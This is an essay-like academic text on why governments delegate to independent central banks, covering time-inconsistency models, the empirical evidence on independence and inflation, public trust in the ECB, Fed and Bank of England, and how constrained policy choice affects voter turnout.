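Delegating for expertise, workload or credibility leads to different patterns than delegating to avoid blame. A government that lacks expertise can be expected to delegate technical questions whether or not the answers are popular, and may take them back once its own officials have learned the subject. An overworked government can be expected to delegate large numbers of routine decisions, such as disability claims, and keep the power to correct them. Neither has a reason to hide its part in the decisions.

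A government that wants credibility must really give up control, including the power to make popular decisions such as cutting interest rates before an election. One that wants to avoid blame would keep as much control as it can without voters noticing. It would delegate shortly before it expects bad news and keep popular decisions for itself, as Machiavelli advised princes to do. Wood describes something like this after the Brexit vote, when May's government created a new department to "take back control" of Britain's borders but passed the concerns of business and trade unions to advisory boards.

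The motives for delegating are hard to separate because one can support another. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, built a formal model in which legislators either make policy themselves or delegate it to an expert bureaucrat, and voters then judge them. Under some conditions, delegation gives the legislators plausible deniability. One explanation is that legislators with nothing to hide also have good reason to consult an expert. A delegated body's expertise is therefore poor evidence that its creators weren't trying to avoid blame. Better evidence would be private papers written before the decision, the timing of the decision, and how ministers behave when the delegate does something they dislike. Mitchell (2021), in *Principals, agents, and passing the buck*, argues that the usual account of principals and agents is incomplete because leaders also use delegation to manage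 blame. A leader who wants a scapegoat may prefer not to watch the agent too closely.

### New Labour and the Bank of England

Labour won the British election of 1 May 1997, and five days later Gordon Brown, the new chancellor, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Until then, chancellors had set rates after monthly meetings with the Bank's governor. By June 1998 the Bank had raised rates from 6.25 to 7.5 per cent in five steps, which hurt exporting manufacturers and people with mortgages. Under the old system, each rise would have been Brown's decision. He still set the inflation target, appointed four of the nine members of the committee that voted on rates, and controlled taxes and public spending. The timing of the announcement, the rate rises and the powers Brown kept are all consistent with blame avoidance.

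It also fits the credibility explanation. Previous Labour governments had devalued the pound in 1949 and 1967 and borrowed from the IMF in 1976, so investors had reason to doubt the party's promises on inflation. Blame avoidance alone doesn't easily explain why a chancellor with a huge majority would give up the power to cut rates before the next election. If he had only wanted to avoid blame for raising rates, he could have followed the Bank's published advice and kept the final decision. Expertise explains less, since the Treasury had its own economists and already received the Bank's advice. Workload explains almost nothing, because the decision came up only once a month.

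Burnham partly attributed New Labour's approach to changes in international finance. In *The domestic origins of depoliticisation in the area of British economic policy*, Buller and Flinders (2005) add a longer history, in which British governments worked in conditions that penalised active, discretionary intervention in industry. For example, James Callaghan's Labour government tried to hold down wages in 1978, faced a winter of strikes, and lost the 1979 election. On this reading, Brown was escaping responsibility for a kind of economic management that ministers had repeatedly failed to deliver. This is still blame avoidance, but it is less cynical, since a government that stops promising what it cannot do may also govern better.

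Brown still often claimed credit for ending "boom and bust", which tied him to the economy's results after he had delegated one of the main ways of influencing them. Labour had also moved the supervision of banks to an independent regulator, the Financial Services Authority. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from the bank Northern Rock. The Treasury had not been able to direct the Authority's supervision of the bank, but it had to guarantee the deposits. The Conservatives blamed Brown, by then prime minister, for designing the system.

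## Central bank independence and the democratic objection to it

In 1997, Labour's record gave investors reason to doubt its promises on inflation. Many economists think people should doubt such promises from any government that controls interest rates, even an honest one, because the government can gain by breaking a promise once people believe it. This is the main argument for central bank independence. Critics answer that interest rates also affect who gets richer and who loses a job, and that voters did not choose the people who set the rates.

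### Why a well-meaning government causes inflation

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have good reason to announce a policy and later have good reason to abandon it. The Nobel Prize's *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) includes one of their examples, a coast where storms are so bad that nobody should settle. The government says it will never pay for flood defences there. But once families have moved in, protecting them costs less than letting their houses flood, so the government pays. People foresee this and move in. The government wanted the best for its citizens throughout, yet they would have been better off if it had been unable to change its policy. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

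Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, analysed the same problem for inflation. In a common textbook version, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages, and y is the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable level. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people, so y = π − πᵉ. The government tries to minimise this loss:

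L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

The government dislikes inflation, and it dislikes output that misses its goal, k. The weight λ measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation. A goal above zero means it wants more output than the economy produces by itself. This can be sensible because, as Barro and Gordon point out, taxes and unemployment benefits may discourage work that would be worth doing.

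Once workers have signed their contracts, the government can treat πᵉ as fixed. It raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation, π, equals the benefit of a little more output, λ(k − y). Substituting for y gives π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.5, k is 4 and people expect no inflation, the government chooses 1.33 per cent. If they expect 1.33 per cent, it chooses 1.78. Expectations settle only when the government has no reason to surprise anyone, so that π = πᵉ. The formula then reduces to π = λk, which is 2 per cent. Because nobody is surprised, output stays at its sustainable level, and the country has 2 per cent inflation with no extra jobs.

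The loss in that case is 6. It would be 4 if the government could bind itself to zero inflation, and only 2.67 if it could promise zero, be believed and then cheat. Barro and Gordon's version of the model gives the same ranking. Because cheating gives the lowest loss, people do not believe the promise, and the government ends up with the worst of the three results.

This problem can arise without anyone being greedy or stupid. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even when all households are identical. Barro and Gordon thought that a government's reputation might partly solve it, since people who have been cheated will expect high inflation next time. But a government that cares little about the future will cheat anyway, and one facing an election next spring may give little weight to the year after.

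### The conservative central banker

Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 remedy was for the government to delegate monetary policy to someone who cares more about stable prices, relative to output, than society does (summarised in Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*). If this banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 per cent, and average output is unchanged. Even measured with society's own λ of 0.5, the loss falls from 6 to 4.08.

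The drawback appears when an unexpected shock hits the economy after workers and firms have agreed wages. The standard example is an oil shock, and Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain, policymakers say* describes a current one, with central banks raising rates or delaying cuts after the war in Iran drove up oil prices. In the model, adding a shock ε to output gives y = π − πᵉ + ε. A banker who can see the shock chooses π = λk − λε/(1 + λ), which leaves output at ε/(1 + λ).

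If the shock is −3, a banker who shares society's λ of 0.5 lets inflation rise from 2 to 3 per cent, and output falls by 2 per cent. The conservative banker lets inflation rise only from 0.4 to 0.67 per cent, and output falls by 2.7 per cent. More people lose their jobs under the conservative banker because she is less willing to let inflation rise to protect employment.

Whether society is better off with the conservative banker depends on k. With k at 4, it is better off unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 6.6 per cent of output, which would be extreme for a rich country. With k at 1, the threshold is about 1.7 per cent, and the choice is much closer.

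The model also allows a simpler remedy. A banker who shares society's λ but aims only for sustainable output, so that k is zero, would produce no inflation on average and would cushion shocks as much as society wants. The bias comes from the banker's goal, which a parliament can set by law without looking for a banker with unusual preferences.

Under either remedy, it is unclear why a government that cannot keep a promise about inflation would keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. Once workers have signed their contracts, it could change the law or pressure the governor. Delegation therefore works only if interference is slow or damaging to the government. This is awkward for democracy because the same obstacles may also stop a newly elected government from doing what its voters asked for.

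### Goals, instruments and what the law guarantees

Economists distinguish a central bank's freedom to choose its aim (goal independence) from its freedom to choose how to reach it (instrument independence). The Bank of England has mostly instrument independence, since the chancellor sets its inflation target. The European Central Bank has more of both, because an EU treaty requires it to keep prices stable but the bank itself defined that as 2 per cent inflation. The credibility argument supports instrument independence but not goal independence.

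A central bank's legal independence, the independence its statute grants, can differ from its actual independence when politicians put pressure on the governor. Researchers measure legal independence by scoring central bank laws. Davide Romelli's index scores them from 0 to 1 on 42 criteria, such as who can dismiss the governor and whether the bank may lend to the government. Eijffinger and de Haan write in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that legal indices differ strikingly for some central banks, although most of the indices derive from the same original.

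Researchers measure actual independence by counting how often governors leave office or by looking for reports of political pressure. Neither is a good measure, because governors also retire, and a government that has appointed a friend has no need to press him. Binder's *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) finds that legal independence is virtually unrelated to how often a bank comes under reported pressure, so a strong law apparently does not keep politicians from trying to influence the bank.

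### Does independence lower inflation?

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no loss of growth. A 1992 study by Alex Cukierman and colleagues also covered developing countries. In his speech *Central bank independence*, Nagel (2026), the president of Germany's Bundesbank, recalls that they found the same pattern in advanced economies but not in developing ones when they measured independence by law. The pattern did appear in developing countries when they measured it by the turnover of governors instead.

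Adam Posen argued in the mid-1990s that these correlations might not mean much. Countries where people and banks hate inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent central bank. Competent government could also help explain the link, as countries with more effective governments tend to have lower inflation, according to Econofact. Berger, De Haan and Eijffinger (2001), in *Central Bank Independence*, reviewed such challenges and still judged the link "quite robust". Later findings were mixed. Nagel, who defends independence, cites a study of more than 100 countries in which independence had a significant effect in only a minority. He also cites two studies that divided countries by wealth and reached opposite conclusions about which group benefits.

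In the largest recent study, *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque followed 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They examined how much faster the money supply grew than the economy, and how far inflation strayed from its target. To get around Posen's problem, they predicted each country's reforms from how independent other central banks in its region were. This works if the neighbours' laws affect a country only by encouraging it to change its own, which is doubtful because low inflation next door can also spread through trade or a shared exchange rate.

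Jung and colleagues also compared countries that made large reforms with countries that made none, and estimated that a large reform cut excess money growth by 2 to 3 per cent after about ten years. Their method based on neighbours gave a much larger estimate, which they attribute to countries having made several reforms. The effect came mainly from reforms made before 2000. It was significant in democracies but not in autocracies, and it was weak or absent in countries that had adopted inflation targets.

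The ECB published the study and employs one of its authors, and Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reported it as a warning from the bank. But several of the results don't fit that warning well. For example, Jung and colleagues found no significant harm when countries reversed their reforms, although only 15 countries had made large reversals, which is too few to show that reversals are safe. The findings suggest that independence had the largest effect where governments faced few other constraints. They are weaker evidence that a rich country with an established inflation target would suffer badly if it weakened its central bank's legal independence.

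There is better evidence that interference in practice does harm. Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and used news reports to judge which were politically motivated. After the political changes, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and the economy grew faster for a while. In economies where most changes were political, long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above target, but expectations had no such relationship with legal independence. The classification relies on judgement and a few countries account for most of the political cases, but the results resemble what happens in the model when a government cheats and gets a brief gain.

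Even the brief gain in output is disputed. Policy Circle's *Why central bank independence still protects the value of money* reports on a seminar that discussed research finding that successful political pressure on a central bank raises prices and expected inflation but not output. Nagel describes a Bundesbank study of President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve since 2025, which found that investors responded by selling shares and dollars, while expected inflation did not rise. Investors seem to have worried more about American institutions than about prices.

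Politicians do not always need to replace the governor to change a central bank's policy. Eijffinger and de Haan, who reviewed the research again in 2026, conclude that political pressure often works, and that populists are not the only ones who apply it. In *Party Personalism and Central Bank Independence*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that governments whose party is built around its leader are more likely to press the central bank in public, nearly always for looser policy. This fits the theory that governments are always tempted towards more inflation.

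### Who gains, who loses and whose values count

A rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts borrowers, and it can put bricklayers out of work because fewer people borrow to build. Unexpected inflation also redistributes wealth. Barro and Gordon calculated that in 1981, when the American government owed about $1 trillion, each extra percentage point of unexpected inflation cut the real value of that debt by about $10 billion, at the expense of its holders.

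The model behind the credibility argument leaves this out, because everyone in it has the same preferences and the same share of the gains. If people differ, the model itself gives them reason to disagree, even if they all understand it. In the earlier example of the conservative banker, with k at 4, a citizen might have a λ of 2, perhaps because she works in construction and recessions hit her hardest. She also benefits from lower average inflation. But she is worse off under the conservative banker once the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 2.4 per cent of output, well below the 6.6 per cent at which the average citizen loses.

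Defenders of independence can argue that almost every public decision has winners and losers, and that parliament can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. This is a good reply where parliament does so, but a weaker one where fiscal rules limit government spending, and no benefit payment fully makes up for a lost career. Elected ministers would also redistribute income if they set interest rates, but the losers could vote against them.

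The objection has grown stronger since the financial crisis. With interest rates near zero, central banks created money to buy government bonds on a huge scale. These purchases lowered long-term interest rates and tended to raise the prices of shares and houses, which benefited people who already owned them. The purchases probably also saved jobs, so their overall effect on inequality is hard to determine. Many central banks also gained new powers to supervise commercial banks. In 2016 Willem Buiter, quoted in de Haan and Eijffinger's *Assessing the threat to central bank independence*, wrote that central banks had become "more powerful and political" since 2007 without becoming more accountable.

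Buiter's complaint is serious because the credibility argument does not cover these tasks. Governments are tempted to surprise wage-earners with inflation, which is a reason not to let them set interest rates, but this does not settle who should supervise banks or decide which assets to buy. Issing, a former chief economist of the ECB who supports independence, holds that only "a clear and narrow mandate" can justify it in a democracy. These powers were useful, however. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) acknowledges that most observers credit central banks with preventing a second Great Depression. In 2008, nobody else could have acted as fast.

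A third difficulty is that economic expertise helps with only part of a rate decision. Economists are better than most voters at the factual question of how much a rate rise will reduce inflation. But their training does not help them decide how much unemployment is worth accepting to get inflation down a year sooner. That depends on λ, the relative weight placed on inflation and unemployment, so two members of a rate-setting committee can agree on every forecast and still vote differently.

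Evidence suggests that central bankers' backgrounds affect their views. Bolhuis and colleagues cite research by Ulrike Malmendier and others which found that policymakers' personal experiences of inflation influenced their policy leanings. They also cite studies which found that central bankers and politicians weigh inflation against output differently. Rogoff's proposal depends on such a difference, because it calls for appointing someone who does not share the public's priorities. The cost of inflation is also less settled than it sounds. Barro and Gordon wrote in 1983 that people consider inflation very costly, but conceded that economists "have not presented very convincing arguments to explain these costs".

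### Can elected bodies change the mandate?

Defenders of independence usually answer that central bankers choose only the means. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan describe independence as protecting the instruments of monetary policy in pursuit of "a democratically assigned mandate". If voters want monetary policy to give more weight to jobs, they can elect a parliament that changes the mandate.

In some countries, elected politicians can change the central bank's goals. Britain's chancellor can give the Bank of England a new inflation target without passing a law. New Zealand's parliament added employment to its central bank's goals in 2018 and removed it in 2023, after a change of government. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law, which is difficult but no more so than for other contested policies. In the euro area, the ECB's main goal is set in a treaty that can be changed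 only if all EU member states agree. German voters who want a different goal can't get one by electing a government that supports it, even if voters in most other member states do the same.

Reforms have also mostly increased independence. Over about fifty years, Jung and colleagues counted large increases in legal independence in 136 countries and large reductions in 15. IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt, reports Romelli's count of 35 increases and 7 reductions since 2016. *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (Romelli, 2022) found that IMF loans, convergence with neighbouring countries, democratic reforms and the election of nationalist governments all drive changes in the law. The imbalance therefore doesn't necessarily show that most parliaments are content with independent central banks, though they may be. Where a government accepted an independent central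 bank to get a loan, it is hard to call the bank's mandate democratically assigned.

A parliament that can change the mandate may still hesitate, because investors could take the change as a sign that it will tolerate more inflation and demand higher interest on government debt. The evidence for this effect is weaker than politicians might suppose, since the 15 reversals had no significant effect, though the political appointments that Bolhuis and colleagues studied are a reason for caution. A new mandate may also change less than parliament hopes. "Price stability" doesn't specify how quickly a central bank must bring inflation down after an oil shock, so the committee chooses λ. New Zealand showed that a parliament can at least tell the committee to consider employment, but it would be hard to write the exact weight into a law.

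In practice, politicians often influence central banks without changing the bank's goal. Scheurer and colleagues studied about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that when populism rose in a country, its central bank's legal independence fell by 4.6 or 11.7 percentage points, depending on the index. Populist governments were no more likely than others to dismiss governors early, perhaps because pressure alone was enough. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque's policy brief on their study, *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, describes a "seesaw effect", in which governments grant independence and then regain control by choosing the governor. Rogoff later held that the letter of the law "has little meaning if political support is lacking", as quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*.

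Private pressure on a central bank is worse for voters than an open change to its mandate. When New Zealand's government removed the employment goal from its central bank's mandate, the opposition could argue against the change in parliament, and voters knew which party to blame. When a finance minister privately persuades a governor to delay a rate rise, the public sees a decision by independent experts, and the minister does not have to defend it.

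## Public trust in independent central banks

A finance minister who pressures a central bank has to consider how voters would react if they found out. In May 1974 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, wrote in a report to his party's leaders that they could not make use of an open conflict with the Bundesbank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side". Ehrmann, an economist at the European Central Bank (ECB), quotes the report, which leaked to the press. He also cites his research with Marcel Fratzscher, which found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low. Trust therefore seems to help protect a central bank's independence.

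It is harder to tell whether independence creates trust. Taking control of interest rates away from politicians could raise trust in whoever sets them, because people would have less reason to suspect that rates were cut to win votes. It could also lower trust, because voters cannot dismiss the new rate-setters. The best test would compare how much people trusted the rate-setters before and after independence. But the ECB has been independent since it opened, and Ehrmann's figures for the Bank of England begin several years after it gained control of rates in 1997. Researchers have mostly studied what makes people trust a central bank that is already independent, and whether people would rather have a politician in charge.

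### The euro crisis and the inflation surge

Net trust in the ECB, as measured by the Eurobarometer, stayed at about 20 to 30 per cent during the bank's first decade. It fell to about −20 per cent during the global financial crisis and the euro-area debt crisis that followed, meaning that roughly 40 per cent of people with an opinion trusted the bank and 60 per cent did not. Trust recovered slowly and was still below its pre-crisis level in autumn 2023. The ECB's legal independence did not change in those years, so independence alone is not enough to maintain public trust.

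People seem to judge the ECB by much more than price stability, its main goal. Ehrmann cites a study of the years 1999 to 2010 in which trust in the ECB rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment and government debt. Once the study took these into account, the gap between inflation and the ECB's target made no difference. Another study found that people judged the ECB by their own country's economy rather than the euro area's. A Spanish builder who lost his job in 2010 might therefore have trusted the ECB less, although its task was to keep prices stable across the whole euro area.

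Inflation stayed fairly close to target in those years, so people may have had little to react to. It rose much further after the pandemic, and more recent research suggests that inflation begins to affect trust once it is high enough to worry people. Net satisfaction with how the Bank of England sets rates to control inflation fell from 40 to 50 per cent in the early 2000s to −20 per cent in late 2023. The Eurobarometer shows no comparable fall for the ECB, but the ECB's own consumer survey and a Dutch survey both recorded a loss of trust. Most of the Dutch respondents also thought that keeping prices stable was the government's job, and their trust in politicians fell too. Many people therefore still hold politicians responsible for price stability decades after politicians delegated it, which limits how much blame politicians can avoid by delegating.

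General attitudes to the EU make figures on trust in the ECB increasingly hard to interpret. Ehrmann finds that the share of Eurobarometer respondents who gave the same answer about trusting the EU and three of its institutions, including the ECB, rose from 28 per cent in 1999–2004 to 58 per cent in the years up to 2023. Trust in the ECB may therefore depend more than before on trust in the EU, which has been fairly high recently. In spring 2025, 52 per cent of people trusted the EU and the same share trusted the Commission, but only 36 per cent trusted their national government (European Commission, 2025). Many people who distrust their national government voted for parties outside it, so this gap does not by itself show that people trust institutions more when these are further from elections.

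The crisis did not have the same effect everywhere, either. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) asked people in spring 2026 how EU membership affected their country's economy. In Greece, 37 per cent said the effect was good, down 27 points from 2006. In Portugal, which also needed a bailout, 81 per cent said so, up 40 points from 2006, although 65 per cent of respondents there thought their economy was in a bad state. The question concerns the EU, not the ECB, and does not measure turnout, but the results suggest that outside control of a country's budget does not always do lasting damage to public opinion.

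### Who trusts central banks

According to the studies Ehrmann reviews, people with higher incomes and more education tend to trust the ECB more, while women, unemployed people and people on the left tend to trust it less. In New Zealand and Britain, older people trust their central bank more than younger people. Trust in the ECB is also lower in regions where people trust others less. These differences have little to do with monetary policy, though some are consistent with its effects. Unemployed people, for example, have more reason than most to want lower interest rates.

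Many studies find that people who know more about finance or central banking trust central banks more. Knowledge may cause trust, but educated people also tend to have better jobs, so they may trust the central bank because they have done well economically. Ehrmann and two colleagues tested part of this question with an experiment in the ECB's consumer survey. Telling people the ECB's inflation target made them think it more likely that the ECB would keep prices stable, but the effect soon disappeared and did not occur among people with little financial knowledge. Also explaining the reasons for the target made the effect larger and longer-lasting, and it then occurred among those people too.

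People may trust a central bank less when they are made to think about it but given no explanation. *Instinctive versus reflective trust in the European Central Bank* (Angino and Secola, 2022) found lower trust in the ECB when people were asked about it late in an interview. According to Ehrmann, this came mainly from people who felt they knew little about the bank's policies. The interview may have reminded them how little they knew without teaching them enough to replace a vague good opinion with a considered one. Central bankers may not be able to fix this just by talking more, since Ehrmann cites research suggesting that more speeches can reduce trust.

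Some people may care less about a central bank's competence than about its honesty or concern for the public. In a survey of German consumers, those who cared about the central bank's competence trusted the ECB more, but those who put more weight on the integrity of its officials and the welfare of ordinary people trusted it less. This fits the fact that a forecast can show that the bank's economists are competent, but not that they care about borrowers.

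### Trust in the bank and support for its independence

Evidence from New Zealand shows that a person can trust a central bank without wanting it to be independent. Hayo and Neumeier (2018) asked people there whether the government should be able to overrule the central bank when it thought this necessary. About a third said yes, a third said no and a third were unsure. People who knew more about the bank and monetary policy were more likely to support its independence, and people who trusted the government were less likely to. Yet in related work that Ehrmann reviews, New Zealanders who trusted government institutions also trusted the central bank more. The two findings are compatible because someone who trusts both the government and the central bank has no strong reason to want the bank to be independent.

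DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, tested whether support for independence depends on who people think would otherwise control the central bank. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, and ran the experiment in August 2024, two weeks after Joe Biden withdrew from the American presidential election. They recruited about 1,500 people from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and party. The sample was slightly poorer, less educated and more Democratic than that of a large American election survey.

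Everyone read how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets interest rates and how the law protects its officials, then rated on a five-point scale whether its independence should decrease or increase. Nearly half wanted no change, about 30 per cent wanted less independence and under 20 per cent wanted more, and the answers hardly varied by party. The researchers then randomly assigned what each person read next. Some read that the president would probably gain power over interest rates if the Federal Reserve lost independence. Others read this along with a passage saying either that Donald Trump or that Kamala Harris was likely to win the election. A control group read nothing about the president. Everyone then answered the same question again.

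Reading about the president's power, without any election forecast, raised support for independence by 24 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers varied). If a standard deviation were one step on the scale, this would be like one person in four moving up a step. Among people who could later remember the information, the estimated effect was 41 per cent of a standard deviation. The control group, which did not get this information, had varied ideas about who would take over. When later asked who they had been told would gain control, about a third named Congress, the president or the Treasury, although their text had mentioned none of them in that role.

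Support also depended on which party was forecast to win. Compared with the control group, support rose by 44 per cent of a standard deviation among partisans who read that the president would gain power and that the other party would probably win, but by only 15 per cent among those who read that their own party would probably win. This comparison was not preregistered. The preregistered one compared partisans who read a forecast with those who read only about the president's power. A forecast of victory for their own party reduced support by 13 per cent of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from 2 to 28 per cent, while a forecast of victory for the other party had no significant effect.

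The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect of information about the president. The difference came mainly from Democrats, and the forecast of victory did not significantly change partisans' expectations compared with reading about the president's power alone. About 80 per cent already expected their own side to win. It is therefore unclear whether support fell because expectations changed or because the passage reminded people of their own candidate.

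After Trump won, the researchers questioned 1,022 of the original respondents again. Democrats had become more supportive of the Federal Reserve's independence and Republicans less so, and many of those who shifted in each party had previously wanted no change. DiGiuseppe and colleagues accept that other events over those three months could have affected opinion, but they struggle to think of one that would have moved the parties in opposite directions. A simpler possibility is that people were copying their leaders. Trump had repeatedly criticised the Federal Reserve, and 60 per cent of the respondents said his position on it sounded at least familiar.

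Economic interests do not explain the results well. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when asked whether higher or lower interest rates would benefit them personally, and the information about the president had about the same effect on people who preferred high rates as on those who preferred low ones. The evidence suggests that support for letting experts decide partly reflects distrust of the politicians who would replace them. This distrust is not only partisan, because support also rose somewhat among people who expected their own candidate to win. Some of them may have disliked giving any president more power, or agreed with economists once they thought about the alternative.

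### Seeing the Federal Reserve as partisan

Independence is meant to keep a central bank out of party politics, but people may not believe that it does. In *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public*, Kuang, Weber and Xie (2025) analysed responses from 5,532 Americans surveyed on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. About 25 per cent thought the Federal Reserve favoured the Republicans, up from 15 per cent in April 2024, and 17 per cent thought it favoured the Democrats. The bank had the same chair on both dates, so the change probably had more to do with the new president than with the bank.

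Kuang and colleagues compared these answers with each respondent's own party, counting independents with whichever party they felt closer to. Twelve per cent saw the Federal Reserve as on their side, 31 per cent saw it as on the other side, and 57 per cent saw it as neutral. People who thought it favoured the other party rated it as less independent and had less trust in its ability to manage inflation and unemployment, and in its concern for the well-being of all Americans. Whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican made much less difference. The two parties gave similar ratings of its independence, and both trusted it more than independents did.

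The direction of causation is uncertain, since people who distrust the Federal Reserve for other reasons may conclude that it favors their political opponents. But distrust alone does not easily explain why Republicans who thought the Federal Reserve was on their side tended to rate it as less free to set policy without government approval. Kuang and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have expected Trump to influence the bank and may not have minded. This explanation is consistent with the fall in Republicans' support for independence after the election.

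The survey also included an experiment on whether information about the Federal Reserve could improve people's views of it. Some respondents read how its governors are appointed for 14-year terms, others about its goals of high employment and stable prices, and others how it had raised interest rates as inflation fell from 9 to about 3 per cent. About 70 per cent of respondents answered further questions a week later. All three messages had made people more likely to regard the Federal Reserve as neutral. The messages about appointments and goals had also made people more likely to have gained trust in its concern for Americans' well-being. None of the messages, including the one about inflation, significantly increased trust in its ability to manage the economy.

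Kuang and colleagues conclude that such messages significantly increase trust, and the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute repeats this in its summary. The results support a narrower claim, that people can learn to see the Federal Reserve as less partisan and more concerned for them. The messages also led people to give more weight to the Federal Reserve's statement when forecasting long-term inflation, which matters for monetary policy even if trust in the Federal Reserve's competence stays the same.

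In a survey experiment in *Fed Up*, Anson (2024) found that Democrats' and Republicans' support for the Federal Reserve diverged when he reminded them that its political independence was declining. He expects the largest future losses of support among voters whose party does not hold the presidency. This is consistent with the finding that Democrats became more supportive of independence after Trump's victory, because a Democrat can want an independent central bank and trust the existing one less if she thinks the president controls it. All of these surveys came before the 2026 court rulings on the Federal Reserve, which may have changed what people believe about its independence.

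### Why trust says little about efficacy

Questions about trust in a central bank measure whether people think it is competent and well-meaning, not whether they feel they have a say in government (their external efficacy). Someone may trust a central bank because she has given up on having a say elsewhere. In late 2024, for example, a Democrat whose party had just lost the presidency probably expected the new government to ignore her. That would lower her external efficacy and give her a reason to want the Federal Reserve out of the president's reach. A Republican might have felt more influential than before and, for the same reason, wanted a weaker central bank. Among such voters, support for experts would rise as efficacy fell.

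Similarly, the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection* reports that people see the EU as useful but distant, and that few are convinced their voice is heard there. Rising trust in the EU or the ECB could therefore mean that people are satisfied with the results but still feel they have no influence over them.

Neither DiGiuseppe and colleagues nor Kuang and colleagues report results on whether people felt they had a say over interest rates. The standard question on external efficacy is too broad to measure this. Researchers could instead randomly tell some respondents that the central bank sets interest rates and others that the president does, then ask whether people like them have any influence over rates. Some people might trust the central bank more but feel they have more influence when the president sets rates, because they can vote against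 him.

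## Voter turnout when governments have little room to choose

After a parliament delegates interest rates, voters still choose the people who set taxes, pensions and public spending. During the euro crisis, several countries lost much of that choice too, because their bailouts came with conditions that any governing party had to meet. People have less reason to vote in an election that decides less, so turnout should fall. Political scientists have tested this prediction in countries open to global markets and in countries that took bailouts. Turnout fell in both groups, but it is harder to show that it fell because voters thought they had no choice.

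### The voting calculus

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs described voting as a decision in which people compare benefits with costs. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook turned the idea into a formula in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

In the formula R = pB − C + D, R is what a person gains from voting, and she votes if it is more than zero. B is the difference it would make to her if her preferred party won, and p is the chance that her vote decides the result. C is the cost of voting, mostly time, and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty as a citizen. If outside constraints force every party to govern in much the same way, B shrinks, and the formula predicts that fewer people will vote. Marshall and Fisher (2013) make this argument about global markets in *Compensation or Constraint?* but acknowledge that critics of the formula consider p too small to matter.

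For example, suppose 10 million people vote for one of two parties, and either party could win by any margin up to a million votes, with every margin equally likely. The chance that one more vote decides the result is roughly one in a million. Suppose the right result is worth £10,000 to a voter over five years, and voting costs her £5 in time and bus fares. Then pB is one penny, and she votes only if D is worth more than £4.99.

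If a bailout removes nine-tenths of the difference between the parties, B falls to £1,000 and pB to a tenth of a penny. If the value of people's sense of duty is spread evenly between nothing and £20, about 75 per cent of them vote before the bailout. Afterwards, only those whose duty is worth between £4.99 and £4.999 stop voting, so turnout falls by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. The fall that researchers found in the bailout countries was about a hundred times larger.

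The political scientist Nils Steiner answers this problem by arguing that D depends on B, and Turnbull-Dugarte (2020) adopts his answer in *Why vote when you cannot choose?* In Steiner's view, people feel a duty to vote because voting lets citizens choose between policies, so they feel it less strongly when no party could carry out a different policy. In the example, if everyone's sense of duty lost £1 of its value, turnout would fall from 75 to 70 per cent. But a theorist can explain almost any change in turnout by supposing that D has changed, so this answer needs separate evidence that people feel less obliged to vote when their government has less room to choose.

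B can also matter if a voter cares about other people. If the right result is worth £100 to each of 10 million others, and she values a stranger's pound at a penny of her own, B is £10 million and pB is £10. Losing most of that £10 could easily keep her at home. Marshall and Fisher add that turnout depends on efforts to get people to vote. When less is at stake, parties spend less on campaigns and the leaders of unions or churches have less reason to mobilise their members. A voter may then stay at home because nobody contacted her, even if she never thought about her chance of deciding the result.

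### Global markets and turnout

Steiner first tested the argument in *Economic globalization and voter turnout in established democracies* (2010), using elections since 1965. Governments in open economies have difficulty raising taxes on companies that can move abroad, and he assumed that voters know this. He found lower turnout in countries whose economies were more integrated into world markets. But when Marshall and Fisher reran his models to compare each country only with itself over time, no significant relationship remained. Countries with open economies may have had lower turnout for other reasons.

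Marshall and Fisher used data from 23 industrialised democracies between 1970 and 2007, during which turnout fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Globalisation rose over the same years, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. To avoid this problem, Marshall and Fisher removed each country's long-term trend and studied the remaining ups and downs. Turnout fell when foreigners owned more of a country's companies and shares, but trade had no systematic effect. The researchers had expected this because investors who dislike a government's policies can withdraw their money quickly, whereas trade shifts more slowly.

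They estimate that foreign ownership could explain up to two-thirds of the fall in turnout, or about 6 percentage points. They also found that foreign ownership was associated with lower public spending, which lowered turnout further. This contradicts the theory that governments compensate the losers from globalisation with higher spending, which would give people more reason to vote.

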